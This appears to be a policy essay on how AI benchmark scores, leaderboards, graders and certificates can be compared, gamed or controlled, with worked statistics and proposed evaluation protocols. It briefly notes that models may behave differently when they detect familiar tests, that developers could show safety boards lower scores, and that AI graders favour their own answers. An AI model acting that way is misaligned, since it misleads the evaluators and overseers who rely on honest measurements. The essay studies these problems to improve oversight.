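A customer or a court can compare two certified systems only if the certifiers measured the same thing in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, recorded 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on its standard setup.

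The two setups differ in their *harness*, the software around a model that controls what information it retains and which tools it can use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It also describes the adapted harness, called a provider adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

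The choice of harness also changes which company is ahead, so two companies could each truthfully advertise first place. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page doesn't name the harness, but these are presumably adapter scores.

### How ARC Prize came to publish two scores

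OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems with settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

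François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses.

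OpenAI's complaint was technically sound, and ARC Prize handled it well by adding a second measure and keeping the first. But OpenAI disliked its score and got a new measure on which it scores much higher, and people repeat the higher number. OpenAI claimed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage compared this figure, which came from the adapter, with the previous model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's results page lists the 7.8% and the 99.9% in the same column.

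A developer wants a high score when it is selling a model, but would probably want a low one if crossing a threshold triggered a safety rule that delayed the release. If it could choose the harness, it could advertise the adapter score and give its safety board the standard one. Anyone who can choose the setup can therefore influence both what customers buy and which models count as dangerous.

### What two scores must have in common

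The harness is one of at least six things that testers have to fix, or at least record, before a comparison means much.

| What to fix | How it can change a score |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company may submit an experimental version that customers never get |
| Tools and surrounding software | GPT-6.2 Astra gains about 30 points from the adapter |
| Number of attempts | A model that solves a task 40% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five tries |
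| Computing budget | On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum |
| Grader | An AI grader may accept a confident answer that a human expert would reject |
| Reporting rules | A company that publishes only its best run looks better than one that publishes them all |

These choices interact. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness.

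Government testers have started to agree on rules. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation* treats producing answers and grading them separately. Graders and scoring criteria should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. An employer comparing two hiring tools should therefore test them as the vendors would deliver them, while someone checking for bioweapons knowledge should use whatever setup draws the most knowledge from each model.

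Reporting rules are easy to overlook because they are often in small print. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. Taken literally, the cost rule would exclude every GPT-6 Astra run, since the cheapest cost more than $17,000.

### Twenty-seven private entries

A leaderboard's owner can also favour some companies through the rules on who may enter, how often, and which results become public. Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could test many variants and publish only the best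 score.

These companies also got more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. When the team increased the site's share of a model's training mixture from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Much of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticised. But simple arithmetic supports the complaint about private testing. Suppose a company enters *n* equally good variants, and each measured score equals the true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. The best score will on average exceed the true quality by

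*σ* ∫ *x* · *n* *φ*(*x*) *Φ*(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

Here *φ* is the density of the standard normal distribution, and *Φ*(*x*) is the probability of a value below *x*. Any of the *n* entries could score highest, which gives the factor *n*, and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower.

| Variants entered | Expected advantage of the best, in standard deviations | In points, if *σ* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
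| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |

The gain comes from hiding the other results, as with the company that shopped for an auditor. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and the copies' scores differed by 17 points, so noise of this size is plausible.

Variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies among the variants with standard deviation *τ*, the best of 27 will lead the average by about 2.0 × √(*τ*² + *σ*²), but only a share *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) of that lead will be real. With *τ* at 5 points and *σ* at 10, the winner would lead by about 22 points but be only 4 or 5 points better than average. LMArena could remove the false part of the lead by discarding the votes used to select the winner and scoring it on new ones.

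LMArena tightened some of its rules, partly because of an earlier dispute over Meta's Llama 4. Meta had promoted an experimental version that ranked second on the site, while the version it released to the public later came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. TNW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, LMArena denied treating companies unfairly and defended private testing, but said it would revise how it chose which models visitors saw.

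### Who paid for FrontierMath

A benchmark's funder may be able to see the questions. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role.

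Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could learn from them which kinds of mathematics to work on, and its competitors couldn't.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and it withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that the score might be lower because OpenAI had used a stronger harness, allowed more computing power or tested on a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced.

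FrontierMath still matters commercially. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, a particularly hard set of the problems. According to TNW, the same announcement first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then 78%, then 83%. This was one of five figures that changed after publication, and not all the changes favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. That may explain the changes, but readers had to compare archived copies of the page to notice them.

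### A limit measured in perplexity

Benchmark scores mostly affect sales and reputation, but OpenAI published a proposal on 22 November 2026 under which one measurement would help determine how fast companies may develop AI.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that the various techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Developers call this stage *pretraining*. The usual measure of success is the *loss*, the average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word). If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it, then for a text of *N* tokens

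loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>  and  perplexity = 2<sup>loss</sup>

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each developer could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures.

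But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it is measured before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game. And the limit would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. For example, a developer close to the limit could stop pretraining early and make up the lost ability in the second stage, where loss isn't measured.

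Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 600 bits to encode the same 1,000-byte text, so they predict it equally well. One divides the text into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 2.4 bits per token and a perplexity of 5.3. The other uses 200 longer tokens, which gives a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8. If the limit were a perplexity of 6, only the first model would have crossed it. Measuring bits per byte of text fixes this, since both models then score 0.6. The companies would still have to agree on the text, because a model that has seen a passage in training will predict it unusually well.

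Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such metric and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures despite the real disadvantage to itself. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures let competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands. OpenAI's willingness to publish them anyway makes it less likely that the proposal is just a manoeuvre. Still, a limit on loss would first constrain whichever developer was ahead in pretraining, and would have much less effect on one that relied on reinforcement learning. The two companies' chief scientists are arguing over which measure should bind them, and both companies have a stake in the answer.

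Kaplan's arguments seem strong enough to rule out a limit based on loss alone. An index that combines many benchmarks would capture the effects of reinforcement learning, but its value would depend on harnesses, attempts and budgets, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores do. Using both loss and an index would make gaming harder. An outside evaluator could also measure the loss itself, on text that people wrote after the model's training ended and that the developer hadn't seen. This takes little computing power, but the evaluator would need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which developers rarely give to outsiders.

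### A public protocol, step by step

A *public protocol* is a published, versioned procedure that no single company can change alone. One for AI tests could work as follows.

1. *Proposals.* Anyone may propose a change, including a developer or a rejected job applicant. The proposal is public and gives the expected effect on existing scores.
2. *Decisions.* A committee of evaluators, operators, developers and people affected by AI considers comments and votes. Developers hold a minority of the seats, and the committee publishes its votes and reasons.
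3. *Version numbers.* The International Network's guidance recommends a numbering scheme that distinguishes major redesigns from small additions and bug fixes. Every score carries the number of the version that produced it. New versions start on dates the committee announces well ahead, so that no company can get the rules changed for a launch. After a redesign, evaluators test several older models on both versions so that readers can connect the two scales.
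4. *Held-out items.* Evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and calculate the final score on another. The guidance suggests starting with two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.
5. *Registration.* Before the final run, the evaluator registers the model version, harness, number of attempts, budget and grader.
6. *Two settings.* Each model takes the test on a standard harness and on one its developer prefers, within Chollet's rule against harnesses designed for the benchmark. The evaluator publishes both scores and what they cost.
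7. *Re-runs.* A second team, with no commercial tie to the developer or the first evaluator, repeats a random sample.
8. *Publication.* Every registered run appears, including crashes and bad results. Anyone who later corrects a score explains what changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI has suggested a similar norm for companies that revise published figures, according to TNW.

Under this protocol, the software company from the earlier example could still privately test 27 versions of its hiring tool for fairness during development. But it couldn't advertise the best result, because only registered runs would produce an official score. It would have to test the best version again on new applications, which would remove most of the advantage that version got from luck.

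Re-running everything would be expensive. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on both harnesses, and the published costs add up to about $359,000. A small evaluator could repeat one run in ten, or only those close to a threshold. The International Network considers it an open question which good practices evaluators with little money should prioritize.

### Crash tests and the institutes' guidance

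The car industry has had an outside yardstick since 1997, when Euro NCAP published its first safety ratings. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers support the organisation, which crashes new cars and awards them up to five stars. Manufacturers can pay to have a car tested, but Euro NCAP writes the test and decides the rating. Volvo's S40 earned four stars within months of the first results, although manufacturers had complained when those results came out that the tests were too severe for any car to do so.

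Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures and makes them harder over time, so a rating means little without its year. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005, but essentially the same design got none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. Making AI tests harder in the same way would stop a developer from advertising a score on a benchmark that every new model passes.

Governments approve cars for sale against legal minimum standards, separately from ratings like these, so a manufacturer whose car gets a bad rating loses customers but may still sell the car. This makes it safer to let Euro NCAP tighten its tests quickly than to let the owner of an AI benchmark change the pass mark for a legal licence at the same speed.

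Manufacturers also design cars for the test. In 2012 an American insurers' group began crashing cars into a barrier at the driver's front corner. Four years later it tried the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one earned a good rating. The group then added a passenger-side test. AI testers need surprise tests like this even more, since a model may behave differently when it detects a familiar test. A car Euro NCAP buys from a dealer has the same design as those sold to other customers, whereas a developer can change the model behind an online service without telling anyone. An AI rating body would therefore have to repeat its tests, preferably through an ordinary customer account.

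The International Network has the technical knowledge to be such a body but doesn't act as one. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Their guidance tells evaluators to record discarded settings, keep full logs and check AI graders against human judgement. Nobody is required to follow it, and the Network doesn't rate models.

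The guidance is also narrow, covering only tests that software can grade automatically and not how to interpret the results. It excludes tests of AI agents, such as ARC-AGI-3, although many of its practices apply to them. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next round of work. A rating body could adopt the guidance now for simple tests and add agent tests later, much as Euro NCAP has added new kinds of crash test.

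### Open rules and secret questions

If an evaluator publishes its questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or because the questions end up in a large collection of web pages. If it keeps them secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or even correct. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, with selective disclosure of sensitive material. This is a good starting point because an evaluator can publish its rules without its questions, just as a school can publish its syllabus and marking scheme while keeping next year's exam secret.

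Anyone can play ARC Prize's public games, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports state-of-the-art scores only on its "semi-private" and private tasks. The private set is "theoretically free from leakage". The semi-private set, which ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra, could leak because when a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions through them. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but it is again judging its own conduct. To remove this doubt, a developer could let the evaluator run the model on secure hardware that neither side controls alone.

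Secret questions are also expensive, which tempts evaluators to use too few. If a model answers 70% of 50 secret questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 57% to 83%. If the model had memorised a few of the public questions, its inflated public score could easily fall within that range and go undetected. With 500 secret questions, the interval shrinks to about 66–74%.

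An evaluator can get most of the benefits of openness by publishing questions after it retires them. Outsiders could then look for errors and bias in last year's test while this year's stays secret. For subjects such as biological weapons, where even old ones could be dangerous, a few outside experts could inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement instead.

### When competitors agree on a standard

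Developers know more about testing than most outsiders, so a protocol committee would benefit from including some of them. But rivals who meet to agree on rules can face scrutiny under competition law. Makers of steel electrical conduit, for example, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its 1980 meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to shield the main company from antitrust liability. A developer could try something similar against a rival's approach to AI, which is a good argument for capping developers' votes and requiring published reasons for the committee's decisions.

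Agreeing on how to measure something carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on how much of it to produce. American courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against its harm to competition. A 2004 law also limits the damages that standards organisations face if they register their activities with the government, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. A joint promise to stop at a certain perplexity would look more like an agreement to limit output, which courts treat more severely.

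In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a fairly similar agreement with Daimler. The three carmakers could have cleaned diesel exhaust better than the law required, but colluded to avoid competing on it. Developers who agreed to slow down for safety would have a far better motive, but they would still be agreeing to hold back a technology.

Pachocki's plan reduces the risk somewhat, because each developer would adopt its limits individually. A court might still infer an agreement if the companies had coordinated their announcements. The safer arrangement is for developers to give data and technical advice to an independent body, which publishes the measure, and for a government to decide whether to set any limit based on it.

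## Who controls what others depend on

An independent body could publish a fair measure of AI systems and still be unable to use it, because a developer can refuse to let anyone measure its model. This is an example of *dependency control*, which is power over something others cannot do without, such as a model, computing power, an official register or the digital keys that make its entries valid. The term isn't settled. Economists who study contracts call much of this power residual control, meaning the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open, while competition lawyers write about gatekeepers.

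Control over something others depend on gives the most power when whoever holds it can act much faster than the others can find a substitute. An employer that needs three months to test a new hiring tool is vulnerable if its supplier can switch off the old one in an afternoon.

### What evaluators borrow from developers

In an early post, METR wrote that its role in auditing depended partly on whether frontier companies were keen to give it the access it needed. METR uses the tokens these companies donate for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that stopped donating could slow work unrelated to its own models.

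| What an evaluator needs | How a developer could withdraw it | How it could bias a result instead |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Refuse, or let an agreement lapse | Offer a version whose safeguards hide some abilities |
| Free use of the model | End the donation | Donate too little for repeated attempts |
| Computing power | Cancel credits or an internal allocation | Leave too little for long tasks or a second run |
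| A model that grades answers | Retire it or restrict its use | Supply a grader that favours related models |

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrate the problem with access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same model, but the public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. An evaluator with an ordinary account can test those safeguards but could easily underestimate what the model would do without them. Anthropic published a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on one cybersecurity benchmark and none for Fable 5.2, so outsiders can't check the published score without Anthropic's permission. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to give safety testers priority as it admitted more organisations to its Mythos models. That would help, but Anthropic would still choose the testers.

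A small token budget can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every fifty attempts, on average. An evaluator with enough tokens for ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, while one with enough for a hundred has an 87% chance. A developer that supplied too few tokens could get a reassuring result without interfering with the test.

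### Models that grade other models

Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. If a grader prefers its own answers, though, it may be biased or its answers may simply be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates the two by taking a single answer and comparing the rank its author gives it with the rank that other models give it. In simple terms,

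self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own author

where first place is rank 1, so a positive number means that the author is kinder to the answer than everyone else is.

In this test on medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. A Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. The bias remained when the researchers hid the source of each answer, which suggests that models favour their own style of answer even if they don't identify it as theirs.

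Other studies found more mixed results. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, though relatively little in GPT-4o. One theory is that graders simply reward text they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) checked this by comparing only the outputs each grader found most predictable. On a scale where 1 means no bias, self-preference was still 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions.

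Graders may also favour other models from the same developer. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA graders gave their own families win rates 3.8% and 2.6% higher than other graders did, while a Qwen grader gave its family a win rate 2.8% lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, ranked models in much the same way with every grader except Gemini 3.1 Pro when it graded alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro also agreed least with human reviewers.

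A bias of a few points could push a borderline hiring tool over the pass mark, though it wouldn't make a terrible one look good. Averaging scores from several graders made by different developers would reduce the bias. If one grader in three added six points, the average would rise by only two. This works less well if the graders favour similar answers, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which graders favoured models that behaved like themselves, even models from other families. This is a good reason to follow the International Network's advice and check AI graders against human judgement. Evaluators could also download a grader and run it on their own machines, so that no developer could alter or retire it halfway through a study.

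### When a supplier changes or stops its service

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to abruptly disable both models for all its customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to begin restoring access the next day, almost three weeks after the order.

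If the software company had built its hiring tool on Fable 5, employers would have lost the tool on a Friday evening, even though neither they nor the software company had done anything wrong. A certificate for the tool wouldn't have helped. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons, but customers would have lost the tool whether or not the government was right. Public bodies outside the United States are especially exposed, because they depend on both an American company and a government that doesn't answer to them.

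Suppliers more often replace a model than withdraw it. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and then 5.2, which scored 51.4% on a benchmark of business workflows where 5.1 had scored 31.4%. But a better average can hide many changed decisions. Suppose the old and new versions of a hiring tool each make the right decision about 90% of applicants. If they make their mistakes on entirely different people, they will disagree about 20% of applicants, or 200 in every thousand, although the tool's overall accuracy hasn't changed. The new mistakes might also fall mainly on disabled applicants, which an audit of the old version couldn't have shown. (Whether the certificate should then lapse is a matter for the next section.)

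*Notice* would give operators time to repeat their tests. If the software company ran 300 randomly chosen applications through the new version and found no serious errors, it could be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors was below about 1%. Suppliers already give notice of some changes. In October, Anthropic told some of its cybersecurity customers that they had until 15 December to stop using API keys, the codes that let software connect to a model. A notice period should have an exception for emergencies, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw shouldn't wait months to fix it.

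*Version-locking* would let an operator keep the exact version it had qualified for an agreed period. The lock would have to cover the safeguards as well as the model, since Fable and Mythos behave differently despite sharing one model. Operators would also need a way to check that neither had changed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent carry a credential showing whether its model is fixed, versioned or attested by its provider. A hospital could then insist on a stronger guarantee than a shop would need. The paper leaves the mechanics to a later paper. However, a locked version would keep its known weaknesses, and the supplier would have to keep it running.

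Portability would make it easier to move to another supplier. Blycha and colleagues cite tests of "governance harnesses", which keep an organisation's rules in software outside the model. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried one on ten models from five vendors. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates was 95.9 percentage points without the harness and 21.9 with it. A public body that kept its rules this way could change models without rewriting them. It would still have to test the replacement, because a gap of 21.9 points is large and the researchers didn't test swapping the model in a working system.

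A *fallback* duty would require operators to have a substitute ready. Anthropic kept its other models running in June, including Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer that had already tested its tool on Opus could have switched quickly. One that hadn't would have had to use an untested tool or go without. But a second model from the same supplier wouldn't help if that supplier went bankrupt, and a second American supplier might not help a foreign ministry if the US government restricted both. How much to spend on a fallback depends on the use. An employer's staff could read job applications themselves for three weeks, but an agency that pays unemployment benefits might not have enough people to do the tool's work.

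### When a platform certifies its rivals

A company that others depend on gains more power if it also decides who is safe enough to connect to its systems. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that act inside a person's online account. For example, a job applicant might let an agent look for vacancies and apply through her account on a jobs site. The site has good reasons to worry about fraud and overload, but it may also sell its own assistant.

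Suppose adapting an agent to a site would cost its maker $6 million and create $10 million of value. Once the maker has spent the money, the site's owner can threaten to block the agent unless the owner gets half the value. The maker would then lose $1 million, so if it expects the threat, it won't adapt the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Giving users an absolute right to bring any agent would solve it, but the maker might then ignore $5 million of fraud that harms other people, for a total loss of $1 million. A certifier could require a safeguard that prevents the fraud for $1 million, and forbid the site's owner to reject an agent that has it. The total gain would then be $3 million.

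Zhang and Xu simulate this trade-off with a formal model. In a version loosely based on online shopping, the value lost fell from 20.2% when the platform decided to 9.6% with certification. Almost all of the gain came from extra investment, worth $3.73 billion a year in the simulation, compared with $0.05 billion from lower risk. These numbers deserve little weight because Zhang and Xu chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data, and the preprint still contains a reminder to check its list of robustness tests against the simulation code.

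They then discuss three ways to organise certification.

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main drawback | When Zhang and Xu favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Knows its own systems and how people abuse them | Can use safety rules to keep out rivals | Low-risk connections, if the platform knows far more than outsiders and has little reason to exclude anyone |
| A public authority | Has legal power and is less likely to favour the platform's products | May be slow and lack technical detail | They give no specific case |
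| Independent bodies under public oversight | Keep technical judgement apart from the platform's interests | Cost money and need protection against capture | The platform competes with the agents, or access matters to the whole market |

These preferences seem sensible, but they don't follow from the model, and Zhang and Xu acknowledge that it doesn't determine who should certify. Its three players are the user, the agent's maker and the platform. It has no certifier with fees to earn or clients to keep, so it can't be used to compare an honest certifier with a lenient one. The false pollution reports in Gujarat suggest this omission is serious.

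### Who may use Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos 5.2. Security teams and life scientists must apply through separate verification programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists factors for assessing security applicants, including the nature of their work, whether Anthropic can confirm who they are, and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force them to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest level of access. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access, and the published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

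This is closer to choosing customers than to certification, and the safety case for it is strong. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the most dangerous kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished repair or a security alert can do much less harm. Early restrictions also gave defenders time to fix important software before attackers had similar models.

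But Anthropic also sells a security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. A competitor needs Anthropic's approval to build a code scanner on the same model. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for such products, although it was working with selected partners on theirs. An auditor needs separate approval to run the model on a client's code. Under Zhang and Xu's criteria, this conflict of interest would count in favour of using an independent certifier.

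None of this shows that Anthropic has rejected a rival for commercial reasons. Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, were on the list of early users that Fortune (2026) published in April. Anthropic should probably keep the power to refuse access to a dangerous model, just as it should keep the power not to release one. An outside body could still help write the access criteria and review refusals that affect competitors or evaluators, since those are the applicants Anthropic has the most reason to keep out.

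### Who would hold the keys to a neutral registry

A register of approved AI agents could itself become indispensable. If employers and jobs sites dealt only with registered agents, whoever ran the register could shut an agent out of the market by cancelling its entry.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie every AI agent that takes consequential actions to a person or company legally responsible for it. The registry would be independent of every AI operator and deployer, so a government wouldn't have to trust a vendor's word about the vendor's own agents. It would record only identities and major legal events, such as a change of ownership. A separate system, called a control plane, would keep the full records, issue each agent's credentials and send out revocations.

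Whoever ran the control plane would therefore hold much of the practical power. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the registrar must be independent of that operator or whether separate roles and keys would be enough. Governments would also depend on the owner of the technical protocols. They could replace the registry's software, but would still need the protocols' steward to maintain the specification and certify that software complies with it. Nooriam, the company that developed the protocols, is the current steward. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could eventually take over, as one did with the encryption protocol that Netscape created for the web.

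Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, tries to reduce the need for a trusted record-keeper. Imagine several companies that share a marketplace for AI agents but don't trust whoever runs it. Kroehl's protocol would publish the underlying data so that participants could repeat the calculations themselves. In the planned full-scale version, the shared evidence would count only if all of these conditions held:

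- At least 31 days have passed since the rules were fixed, without a valid public veto.
- At least 101 participants have passed checks for fake identities.
- The participants fall into at least four independent groups.
- No participant has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No group has more than 33% of the total.

The last rule makes a fourth group necessary, because three groups with 33% each would account for only 99%.

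Repeating a calculation exposes arithmetic errors but not errors in the data. If the registry recorded a hundred puppet accounts as separate companies, everyone who checked would get the same wrong answer. Kroehl would look for puppets by measuring how much the accounts' endorsers overlap, but nobody has tested the thresholds against a serious attack. At first, only people who had signed a data-processing agreement could do the checking. The five conditions also concern only the number of participants and how power is spread among them, so they can't show on their own whether the marketplace was right to reject a particular agent.

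Both proposals are designs that have not been tested as institutions. Blycha and colleagues call their statements about preventing failures "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. Kroehl's underlying system has been running since March 2026, but one organisation operates the registry, which holds only dozens of agents. The full version still lacks several prerequisites, including a register of participants.

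Somebody would have to hold the keys in either design. Under Kroehl's plan, destroying a key would make a participant's permanent record anonymous. This is meant to satisfy privacy law, but it would also let the holder of the key erase the link between a company and its conduct. For transactions between companies, Blycha and colleagues propose that an action go ahead only if a set number of named parties approve it separately. A registry could apply the same rule to itself. It might give one key each to a regulator, a court, a consumer group, a university and an industry body, and require three of the five to agree before anyone could remove an agent.

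If each of the five holders had a 5% chance of losing its key to attackers in a given year, and those chances were independent, the attackers would have about a 0.1% chance of getting the three keys they needed. With a single holder, the chance would be 5%. Most of that advantage would disappear if all five kept their keys with the same cloud company.

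## Withdrawing approval and challenging decisions

Suppliers keep changing AI systems after evaluators examine them, so a certificate for the hiring tool may no longer describe the version employers use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions behind each finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. A finding would lapse automatically once an important condition no longer held.

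A certificate can end or be limited in four ways. *Expiry* happens on a date set in advance and needs no decision. *Suspension* pauses the certificate while someone investigates. *Restriction* narrows what it covers, for example to adult patients. *Withdrawal*, also called revocation, ends it early, and the supplier must pass a new examination to get another.

### When a certificate should stop counting

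Relying on expiry alone can leave an unsafe system certified for years. The European Commission's *Article 44*, from the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, lets certificates last up to four years for stand-alone high-risk systems and five for AI inside regulated products. If a system becomes unsafe at a random point in a four-year term and nobody notices, it will stay certified for another two years on average. A developer that releases a model every two months would release a dozen in that time.

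Shorter terms would help but would also require more examiners, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year and again after a major release or serious incident, and would rely on continuous automated monitoring of the live system's behaviour.

Other events should prompt action before the expiry date. The responses below are one reasonable scheme.

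| Trigger | First response | When to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Suspend, unless the certificate already allows for the change | The new version fails its examination |
| Serious incident | Suspend if it could happen again soon | The system caused it and the supplier can't fix the cause |
| Failed re-check | Repeat the test quickly | The second test confirms the failure |
| False evidence | Suspend at once | The supplier lied, or the true evidence would not have earned approval |

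A single failed re-check may not justify withdrawing approval, because sound systems sometimes fail by chance. If a sound system fails 5% of re-checks and the certifier does four a year, the system has a 19% chance of failing at least once. Requiring a second, independent failure cuts that to about 1%. False evidence is more serious because it casts doubt on everything else the supplier submitted.

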